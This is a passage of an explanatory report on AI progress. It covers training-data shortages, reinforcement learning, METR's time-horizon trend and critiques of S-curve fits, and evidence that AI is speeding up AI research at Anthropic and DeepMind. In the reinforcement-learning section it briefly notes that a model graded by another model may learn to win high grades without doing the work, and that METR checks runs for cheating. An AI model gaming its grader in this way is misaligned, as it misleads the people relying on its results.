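Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Adding all of this to the indexed web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Companies are unlikely to get most of it, because competing firms own it, people wrote much of it in private, and using it would raise legal problems. Its quality is probably lower as well.

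Companies also license text from publishers and buy books to scan. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and 1 million used books at a time in 2026. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.35 percent of Qwen3's training set. Books may be worth buying for their quality or subject matter, but they add little to the total amount of text. Developers rarely publish how much these purchases improve their models.

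Paying people to write would be slower still. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for writing makes more sense for small amounts of expert text in fields where good text is scarce.

The shortage also differs between languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. The shortage is far worse for languages such as Basque and Slovenian, which had only around 100 million tokens of filtered text in a dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues cite. The small experiments on repetition apply most directly to languages like these.

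### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can produce a training signal without any new human writing. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model that solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in twenty attempts. Unlike training on unfiltered model output, this process adds information the model did not have, namely which of its answers were right.

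In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model already trained on ordinary text and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepMind's AlphaZero is an even stronger example, since it learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself.

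In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempt to learn from. Even a useful attempt may take 10,000 tokens and yield only one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong, while ordinary text gives the model feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning therefore needs less text but a great deal of computing power.

This extra training may also make a model more reliable without teaching it much that is new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, models without the extra training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. They studied open models from early 2025, and longer training may well give better results.

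The largest limitation is that many tasks have no reliable automatic check. A program can run code or check a proof, but it can't easily test whether a business plan is wise or a biography is fair. Developers can use another model to grade such work, but the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the job well. Results on tasks that need judgement have so far been weaker.

### The comparison with food supply

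Bhardwaj and colleagues list a lack of new data as one barrier to AI growth, much as *The Limits to Growth* treated resources and farmland as limits. In both cases, early estimates counted only what people knew how to use at the time. Plant breeders and fertilizer makers increased the harvest from each hectare, and AI developers learned to get more from each token and to use web pages they had previously rejected.

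But demand for food grew much more slowly than demand for training data. World cereal yields roughly tripled in sixty years. At the 2.1 percent annual population growth of the late 1960s, a tripling of supply would cover 53 years of rising demand. Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, so the supply of data would have to triple every 15 months to keep up, unless growth in demand slowed.

It is also harder to substitute one kind of training data for another than one food for another. Wheat from one country can feed people in another, but a million algebra problems with checked answers may teach a model little about nursing. Some skills do carry over. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to English text could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even when models were tested only on language tasks. Still, nobody has shown that problems with checkable answers can replace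 human writing in every field where it is useful.

A shortage of training data would also have different consequences from a shortage of food. People cannot postpone eating, but a company short of text can build a larger model, use more computing power for reinforcement learning, or accept slower progress. A data shortage would therefore probably reduce the gains from extra computing power gradually, and more in some fields than in others.

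### Signs that data is slowing progress

Lovelace and colleagues write that data rather than compute is already the bottleneck, and Baron and colleagues write that natural sources of data are running out. Their experiments don't test either claim, because both groups deliberately limited their models to small amounts of text. Baron and colleagues cite Villalobos and colleagues' forecast in support of their claim, and write that training sets would match the stock of available text in 2026. That was the earliest year in the forecast's range, two years before the median.

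The best evidence would come from two large models trained with the same compute, one on much more unique text than the other. If the extra text still made a large difference after the developers had tried repetition and synthetic data, data would be limiting progress. The leading companies could run this experiment, but they have little reason to publish it.

Outsiders could look at spending instead. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies spent far more on computing than on acquiring data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Sharply rising prices for expert writing or private archives would be a sign of scarcity. High spending on synthetic data is harder to interpret, because companies would also pay for it if it simply trained models better.

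Another sign would be slower progress in fields that depend on human writing while mathematics and programming kept improving. Researchers would have to rule out another explanation, that progress is easier to measure where answers are easy to check.

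## Measured AI capability and the search for a turning point

Most of what researchers know about the speed of AI progress comes from tasks with checkable answers, and METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on such tasks. That time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before. But in February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025.

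### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each AI model tries every task six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating.

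For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is its time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

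The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's contractors are also new to each task, so they may need far longer than an employee who already knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

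### A shorter doubling time

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR recalculated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

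| METR's report | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | from 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | latest trend | 3.6 months |

Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2023 was 5.4 months on the old task set and 4.3 months on the new one. The change in tasks therefore accounts for about half of the drop from 6.4 to 4.3 months, though the two versions also covered slightly different models.

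The choice of rate makes a large difference to a forecast. This table starts from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| 4.3 months | 187 hours | 1,290 hours |
| 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,740 hours |

By late 2028, the horizon would be about seven 40-hour weeks at the slowest rate and well over a working year at the fastest. The two projections differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than nine after two. The original paper predicted that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, by March 2030. If a month is 167 working hours, the horizon would reach that length in about nine months at the fastest rate and 18 months at the slowest, both well before the deadline.

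### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve with three parameters:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

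Here h is the horizon and d is the model's release date. The parameter γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the speed of growth, and δ₂ sets the timing. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The inflection point is at half the ceiling, so the fitted ceiling must have been a little over three hours.

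METR decided against fitting a logistic curve. It saw no sign that growth was slowing, and small changes in early data can enormously change the curve's ceiling, as they did in fits to the first American censuses.

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. They proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

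The curve b(d) represents the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The curve r(d) represents reasoning training and applies only to models that have had it. The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and in June 2026 for reasoning. Once both curves flatten, progress stops unless somebody invents a third technology.

Suppose three such technologies each double a model's horizon every year until they mature. Together they raise it eightfold a year. Growth falls to fourfold a year when the first technology matures, to twofold when the second does, and stops when the third does. A new technology can also speed up growth for a time, as industrialization did in Udny Yule's account of population growth.

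Such a sequence can end, as it did in aviation. Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten how airspeed records rose through several generations of engines until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour and nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

### Why the newest models decided the fit

The simple logistic curve typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential curve missed by about 18. This gap is weaker evidence for the logistic curve than it seems, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize the squared error in raw time, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit.

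GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. If a curve is 50 percent too high for both, the errors are 2.7 and 86.5 minutes, and their squares are about 7 and 7,500. The error for Codex-Max therefore counts about a thousand times as much. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison between the two curves unfair.

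The inflection date therefore depends on a handful of models from 2025. The horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for Codex-Max 217 days later, a doubling time of 247 days. That looks like a slowdown from the long-run doubling time of 196 days. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after Codex-Max, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks. Ending the series with Opus 4.5 instead gives a doubling time of 137 days.

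Ge and colleagues did not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published the model's result seven weeks before the date on their paper. Their turning point disappears when that one model is added, so it is weak evidence of a plateau. But adding the model would not have settled whether there is a plateau, because the 95 percent interval for its result runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

### What the next models did

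Eleven days after the date on the S-curve paper, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the S-curve's ceiling of a little over three hours. METR had changed some tasks in the meantime, but this raised its estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent and for GPT-5 by 55 percent, far too little to explain the difference.

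The two-technology model allowed more growth, staying close to METR's old exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelling off. But continuing the old trend from Codex-Max would have given only about four hours in February 2026, so the exponential forecast was too low as well.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They had written that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they considered continued exponential growth plausible, so it would be unfair to judge the paper as though it had promised a ceiling of three hours. Their general point, that an exponential trend can end, doesn't depend on their curve. But the curve gave no useful information about when the trend would end.

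Epoch AI used a better test in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series, then checked how well they predicted the scores of later models, mainly over the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best described the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This resembles the two-technology idea, except that the lines have no ceilings.

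A fourth index, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. None of Epoch's eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison could have revealed a slowdown only as a bend in a straight line, and the bend it showed was upward.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the best measured horizon would be at the end of the year. It was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but her median forecast was 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

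She abandoned that forecast within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

The 27 hours METR reported in November is just above Cotra's original median and well below her revised guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks, and her guess was for tasks like the old ones. Even so, her first forecast looks better than she thought in March. Forecasters easily overcorrect after a surprise, as American demographers did when they raised their birth assumptions during the baby boom.

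Other forecasters had expected too much. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier arguments for progress so fast that models might have reached eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but companies' much larger training runs had not produced the expected jump.

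By early 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks left, success or failure on one or two could change a model's estimated time horizon by many hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Benchmark saturation usually makes progress seem to level off, but here it mainly made the estimates less certain, because the tasks put almost no upper limit on the horizon of a model that solves nearly all of them.

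Cotra suggests that many very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. A team can divide up a project that would take one person a month, whereas one person usually has to debug a failing test alone. If she is right, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and the horizon could rise faster than exponentially without a matching gain in ability. She doubts that splitting projects up will work completely, because people who work on one part still benefit from understanding the rest.

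### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander wrote his essay in reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but points out that knowing this doesn't help a forecaster predict when. His leading example of a slowdown predicted too early is the 2026 S-curve. Others include the UN's birth projections and energy forecasts that repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off.

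He says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so the rule gives it a median of seven more years.

The reasoning assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend is seven years old and ends within two more, its total length will be less than nine years, and more than seven-ninths of it must already be over. The chance of observing it that late is two-ninths, or 22 percent. More generally:

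chance of ending within x years = x/(a + x)

where a is the trend's age. For the AI trend, this gives 12.5 percent for one year and 50 percent for seven.

The answer depends on the starting date. If the faster trend is dated from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it is a little over two years old in December 2026, and its chance of ending within two years is 47 percent. The rule also covers any change in the trend, so the 22 percent includes the chance that progress speeds up.

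The 1960 population formula is a hard test for the rule. The population estimates used for the formula went back to the time of Christ, so the rule would have given the trend a median of 1,960 more years. The growth rate peaked in 1968 and then fell, and population totals began to diverge from the formula around 1993.

| Assumed start of the trend | Chance of ending by 1968 | Chance of ending by 1993 |
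|---|---|---|
| Time of Christ | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| About 1700 | 3% | 11% |

The rule made the actual outcome look extremely unlikely. It does better with the later starting date, but researchers identified that date only decades later. A forecaster in 1960 also knew something about what drove the trend, because birth rates in rich countries had already fallen. Alexander's rule is meant for people without such information.

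One failure does not refute a rule that gives probabilities. If the chance was 0.4 percent, about one such trend in 250 should end that soon. The 1960 formula is famous because it failed, and few people write about trends that continued. Alexander's examples have the opposite bias, since he collected cases in which forecasters expected a slowdown too soon.

A fair test of the rule would need trends chosen without knowledge of how they turned out, such as every series in a 1960 statistical yearbook. If the rule is right, about half of them changed course by the time they were twice as old. For AI, a forecaster can also use what is known about chips, money and data, which is incomplete but better evidence than the trend's age.

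### Why the vertical axis matters

Demographers agree on what they are counting, even when they disagree about how many people live in Nigeria. A time horizon, by contrast, depends on which tasks METR chooses and whom it hires to do them. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

The human times for long tasks are especially uncertain because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this kind of uncertainty included. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about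 four months of progress. The analysis could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a difference that could also change the doubling time.

A larger problem is that the shape of the trend depends on the scale used to measure capability. When the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, capability grows exponentially if measured in hours but roughly linearly on the ECI.

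When AI capability is measured in hours, an S-curve has an inflection point, but on a logarithmic scale the same curve bends downward from the start and has none. A complete plateau would appear on both scales, but an inflection point may exist only because of the units. Population has a natural unit, so the year in which the world added the most people is a real event.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing scale can settle how large an improvement in AI is. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises very quickly as a task gets harder for them. For example, METR's own engineers were about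 ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code.

Lewis also suggests why horizons began growing faster in 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 98 percent of the time, it finishes the task 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.5 percent, 61 percent. Steady improvement could therefore have looked like an acceleration when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. This is plausible, but Lewis does not show that it accounts for the whole change.

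### Where an extra minute means little

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks instead of assuming its form.

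They found that the assumption works fairly well for most task lengths but fails between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for a model. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version was also better than METR's method at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit.

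The best models went from 2 to 30 minutes between 2023 and early 2025. That is almost four doublings, but they may have required little extra ability. This weakens the case for treating every doubling as an equal step.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled estimates almost matched METR's original chart. METR's trend may therefore be a good guide to how quickly models improve on these tasks, even if the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

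They warn that the relationship could change again for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours are about equally hard for a model, a small improvement could raise its horizon sharply. If difficulty instead rises steeply with length, the horizon could seem to level off while models keep improving at the same rate. A bend in the chart would need confirmation from other measures before anyone could call it a turning point.

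Those measures do not always agree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about why OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text had broken from their earlier trend when the ECI had not. METR tentatively attributes the difference to how much each model benefits from producing longer answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes faster progress on a similar index that covers Anthropic's models, although METR was unsure of the cause. These results point to steady or faster progress.

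### Work that needs judgement

The November update also included tasks without a simple right answer, and models did worse on them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results show a gap in ability, but one round of tests can't show whether it is closing.

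*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

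If the gap at OpenAI stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months of data from one company is a short record.

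## AI systems speeding up AI research

AI models do best on work that a program can check, and much of AI research fits that description. A researcher changes some training code, runs it and sees whether the resulting model is better. If AI systems take over more of this work, better models will speed up the research that produces the next ones. This feedback loop could accelerate capability growth even if companies stopped adding chips.

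### Turning money into researchers

In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander compared this loop with the one that sped up population growth until richer families began having fewer children. Machines replaced much of the labor that extra people would have supplied, but they couldn't invent anything. Rich societies could send more people to college, but they no longer had a dependable way to turn money into ever more researchers.

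If an AI model can do research, a company can buy more chips and run more copies of it, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Alexander thought this could restart hyperbolic growth until something else ran short, even if the AI was not much smarter than people.

A later Open Philanthropy report used economists' growth models and reached a similar conclusion. If AI could replace human workers in both production and research, the report found it plausible but far from certain that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, about ten times today's rate. One objection discussed in the report is that a few tasks that resist automation could hold back all the others.

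OpenAI employs thousands of people, but its chips could eventually run millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, each doing one such task a day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it applies only once models match human experts at today's running costs.

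Companies have started to buy research labor in the form of AI. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), AI use by the company's median researcher rises from close to $0 a day in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart doesn't show how much extra research this produced.

### A growth equation for AI research

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability or output a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

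dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

In one model of research progress, the level of technology, A, grows at a percentage rate of E^λ/A^β, where E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort stays constant and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Progress in computer chips, farming and drug development has followed this pattern, with ever more researchers needed to keep up the same pace.

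Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling. If r is above 1, this is the 1960 population formula with software in place of people, and it also reaches infinity at a finite date. Physical limits on computing must push r below 1 before then, though nobody knows how soon.

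Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The table compares this with a case where λ is 0.8 and β is 1. Both cases start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace in training.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.39 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
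|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

In the faster case, software becomes about 500 times as efficient in under a year and a half, by which time the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. The formula reaches infinity after 19 months. In the slower case, the same improvement takes more than six years, and the growth rate falls by about 70 percent.

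Existing data can't rule out either case. A value of 0.8 lies within the 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort by counting the people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Their data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from extra chips. That would make r too high for a company whose chips were fixed. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training could make r too low.

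### How strong the loop is today

The condition for full automation doesn't apply today, because people still do much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for partly automated research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper assumes that research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, which implies that a 1 percent rise in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1 percent. In Epoch's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score by 6.5 points, and the paper assumes that multiplying software efficiency by the same amount has the same effect. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

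By one estimate, each one-point improvement in AI models has raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers said in early 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, while estimates from early 2025 had shown almost no gain. Models improved by 16 points in between, and 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

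Even the 9 percent average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, although they thought they had worked faster. But an average over 16 points would not show any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each new point now adds more than earlier ones, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

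### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on training, benchmarks and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

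METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its speed-up is not real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

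METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this guess very uncertain. At that share, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR thought other factors had contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. A new training method can also produce a speed-up of this size, as the one behind reasoning models did.

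Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's staff saw that evidence and had the right to disclose that their conclusions depended on it. This makes the finding much more credible than a company's claim about itself, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

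Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any errors they make in judging their own work would affect it. The company's engineers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

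A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that r is above 1, because a company's research effort jumps when it first hands research to AI, and that speeds up progress even if r is only 0.8. Progress later fades if r is below 1 and keeps getting faster if r is above 1. METR's 1.9 is an average over one year, and Anthropic was adding chips throughout that year. A growth rate that kept rising after the company's computing power had stopped growing would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

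### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in research labor, because capability depends on both software and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires software to contribute three units, triple what it did before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

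Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labor must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. The match is weak support, since self-reports of this kind have been unreliable and Cotra's figure rests on several rough assumptions. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If the gain in labor is tenfold, the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated may already be out of date. But their threshold applies to all research effort, and labor is only one part of it.

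### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

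A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements may not conflict. Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from models to better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to accelerate growth. AI could contribute a great deal at DeepMind and still only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

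The contrast with Anthropic could come from differences in models, ways of working or indexes. DeepMind's result is a good reason not to assume that METR's estimate holds for the whole industry.

### Compute for experiments

As populations grew, each extra person could try out ideas on a nearby field, but AI researchers have to share chips. A company with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips can't run ten times as many experiments.

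A fixed supply of chips could change the outcome of the growth equation. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and the λ of 1.40 reflects growth in both, then letting only labor grow halves the exponent to 0.70. With β still at 1.01, r drops from 1.39 to 0.69, and progress fades.

Better software might get around this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. That would work if researchers could reliably predict the results of large training runs from small experiments, and they have already made useful predictions from very small models. But some methods help much more at large scale. From limited data, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible if companies have to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

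Experiments already take most of the research compute at the few companies with published estimates. A company could buy more chips for experiments, but the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would then grow no faster than the supply of chips allows.

### Choosing what to work on

Research also requires judgement about which questions are worth asking. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole project only ten times faster.

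Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an Anthropic test, Claude models from 2025 made better choices than people half the time, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. However, choosing among possible next steps is easier to test than inventing a new line of research. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

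If AI is better at some parts of AI research than others, it could cause a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total falls from $2 million to $1.1 million. Even if AI made that process free, the total would still be $1 million, and any further savings would have to come from the other process.

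Some of the most striking results come from work that has such a limit. Tom's Hardware reports on an Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains must end once the code wastes no computing power. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

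### Waiting for results

A large training run can take three months or more. In the table's faster case, software efficiency doubles in less time than that by the third doubling. Companies could reach that pace only by making many improvements without training a new model from scratch. They can do some of this by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning or better tools, but nobody knows how much improvement these methods can produce.

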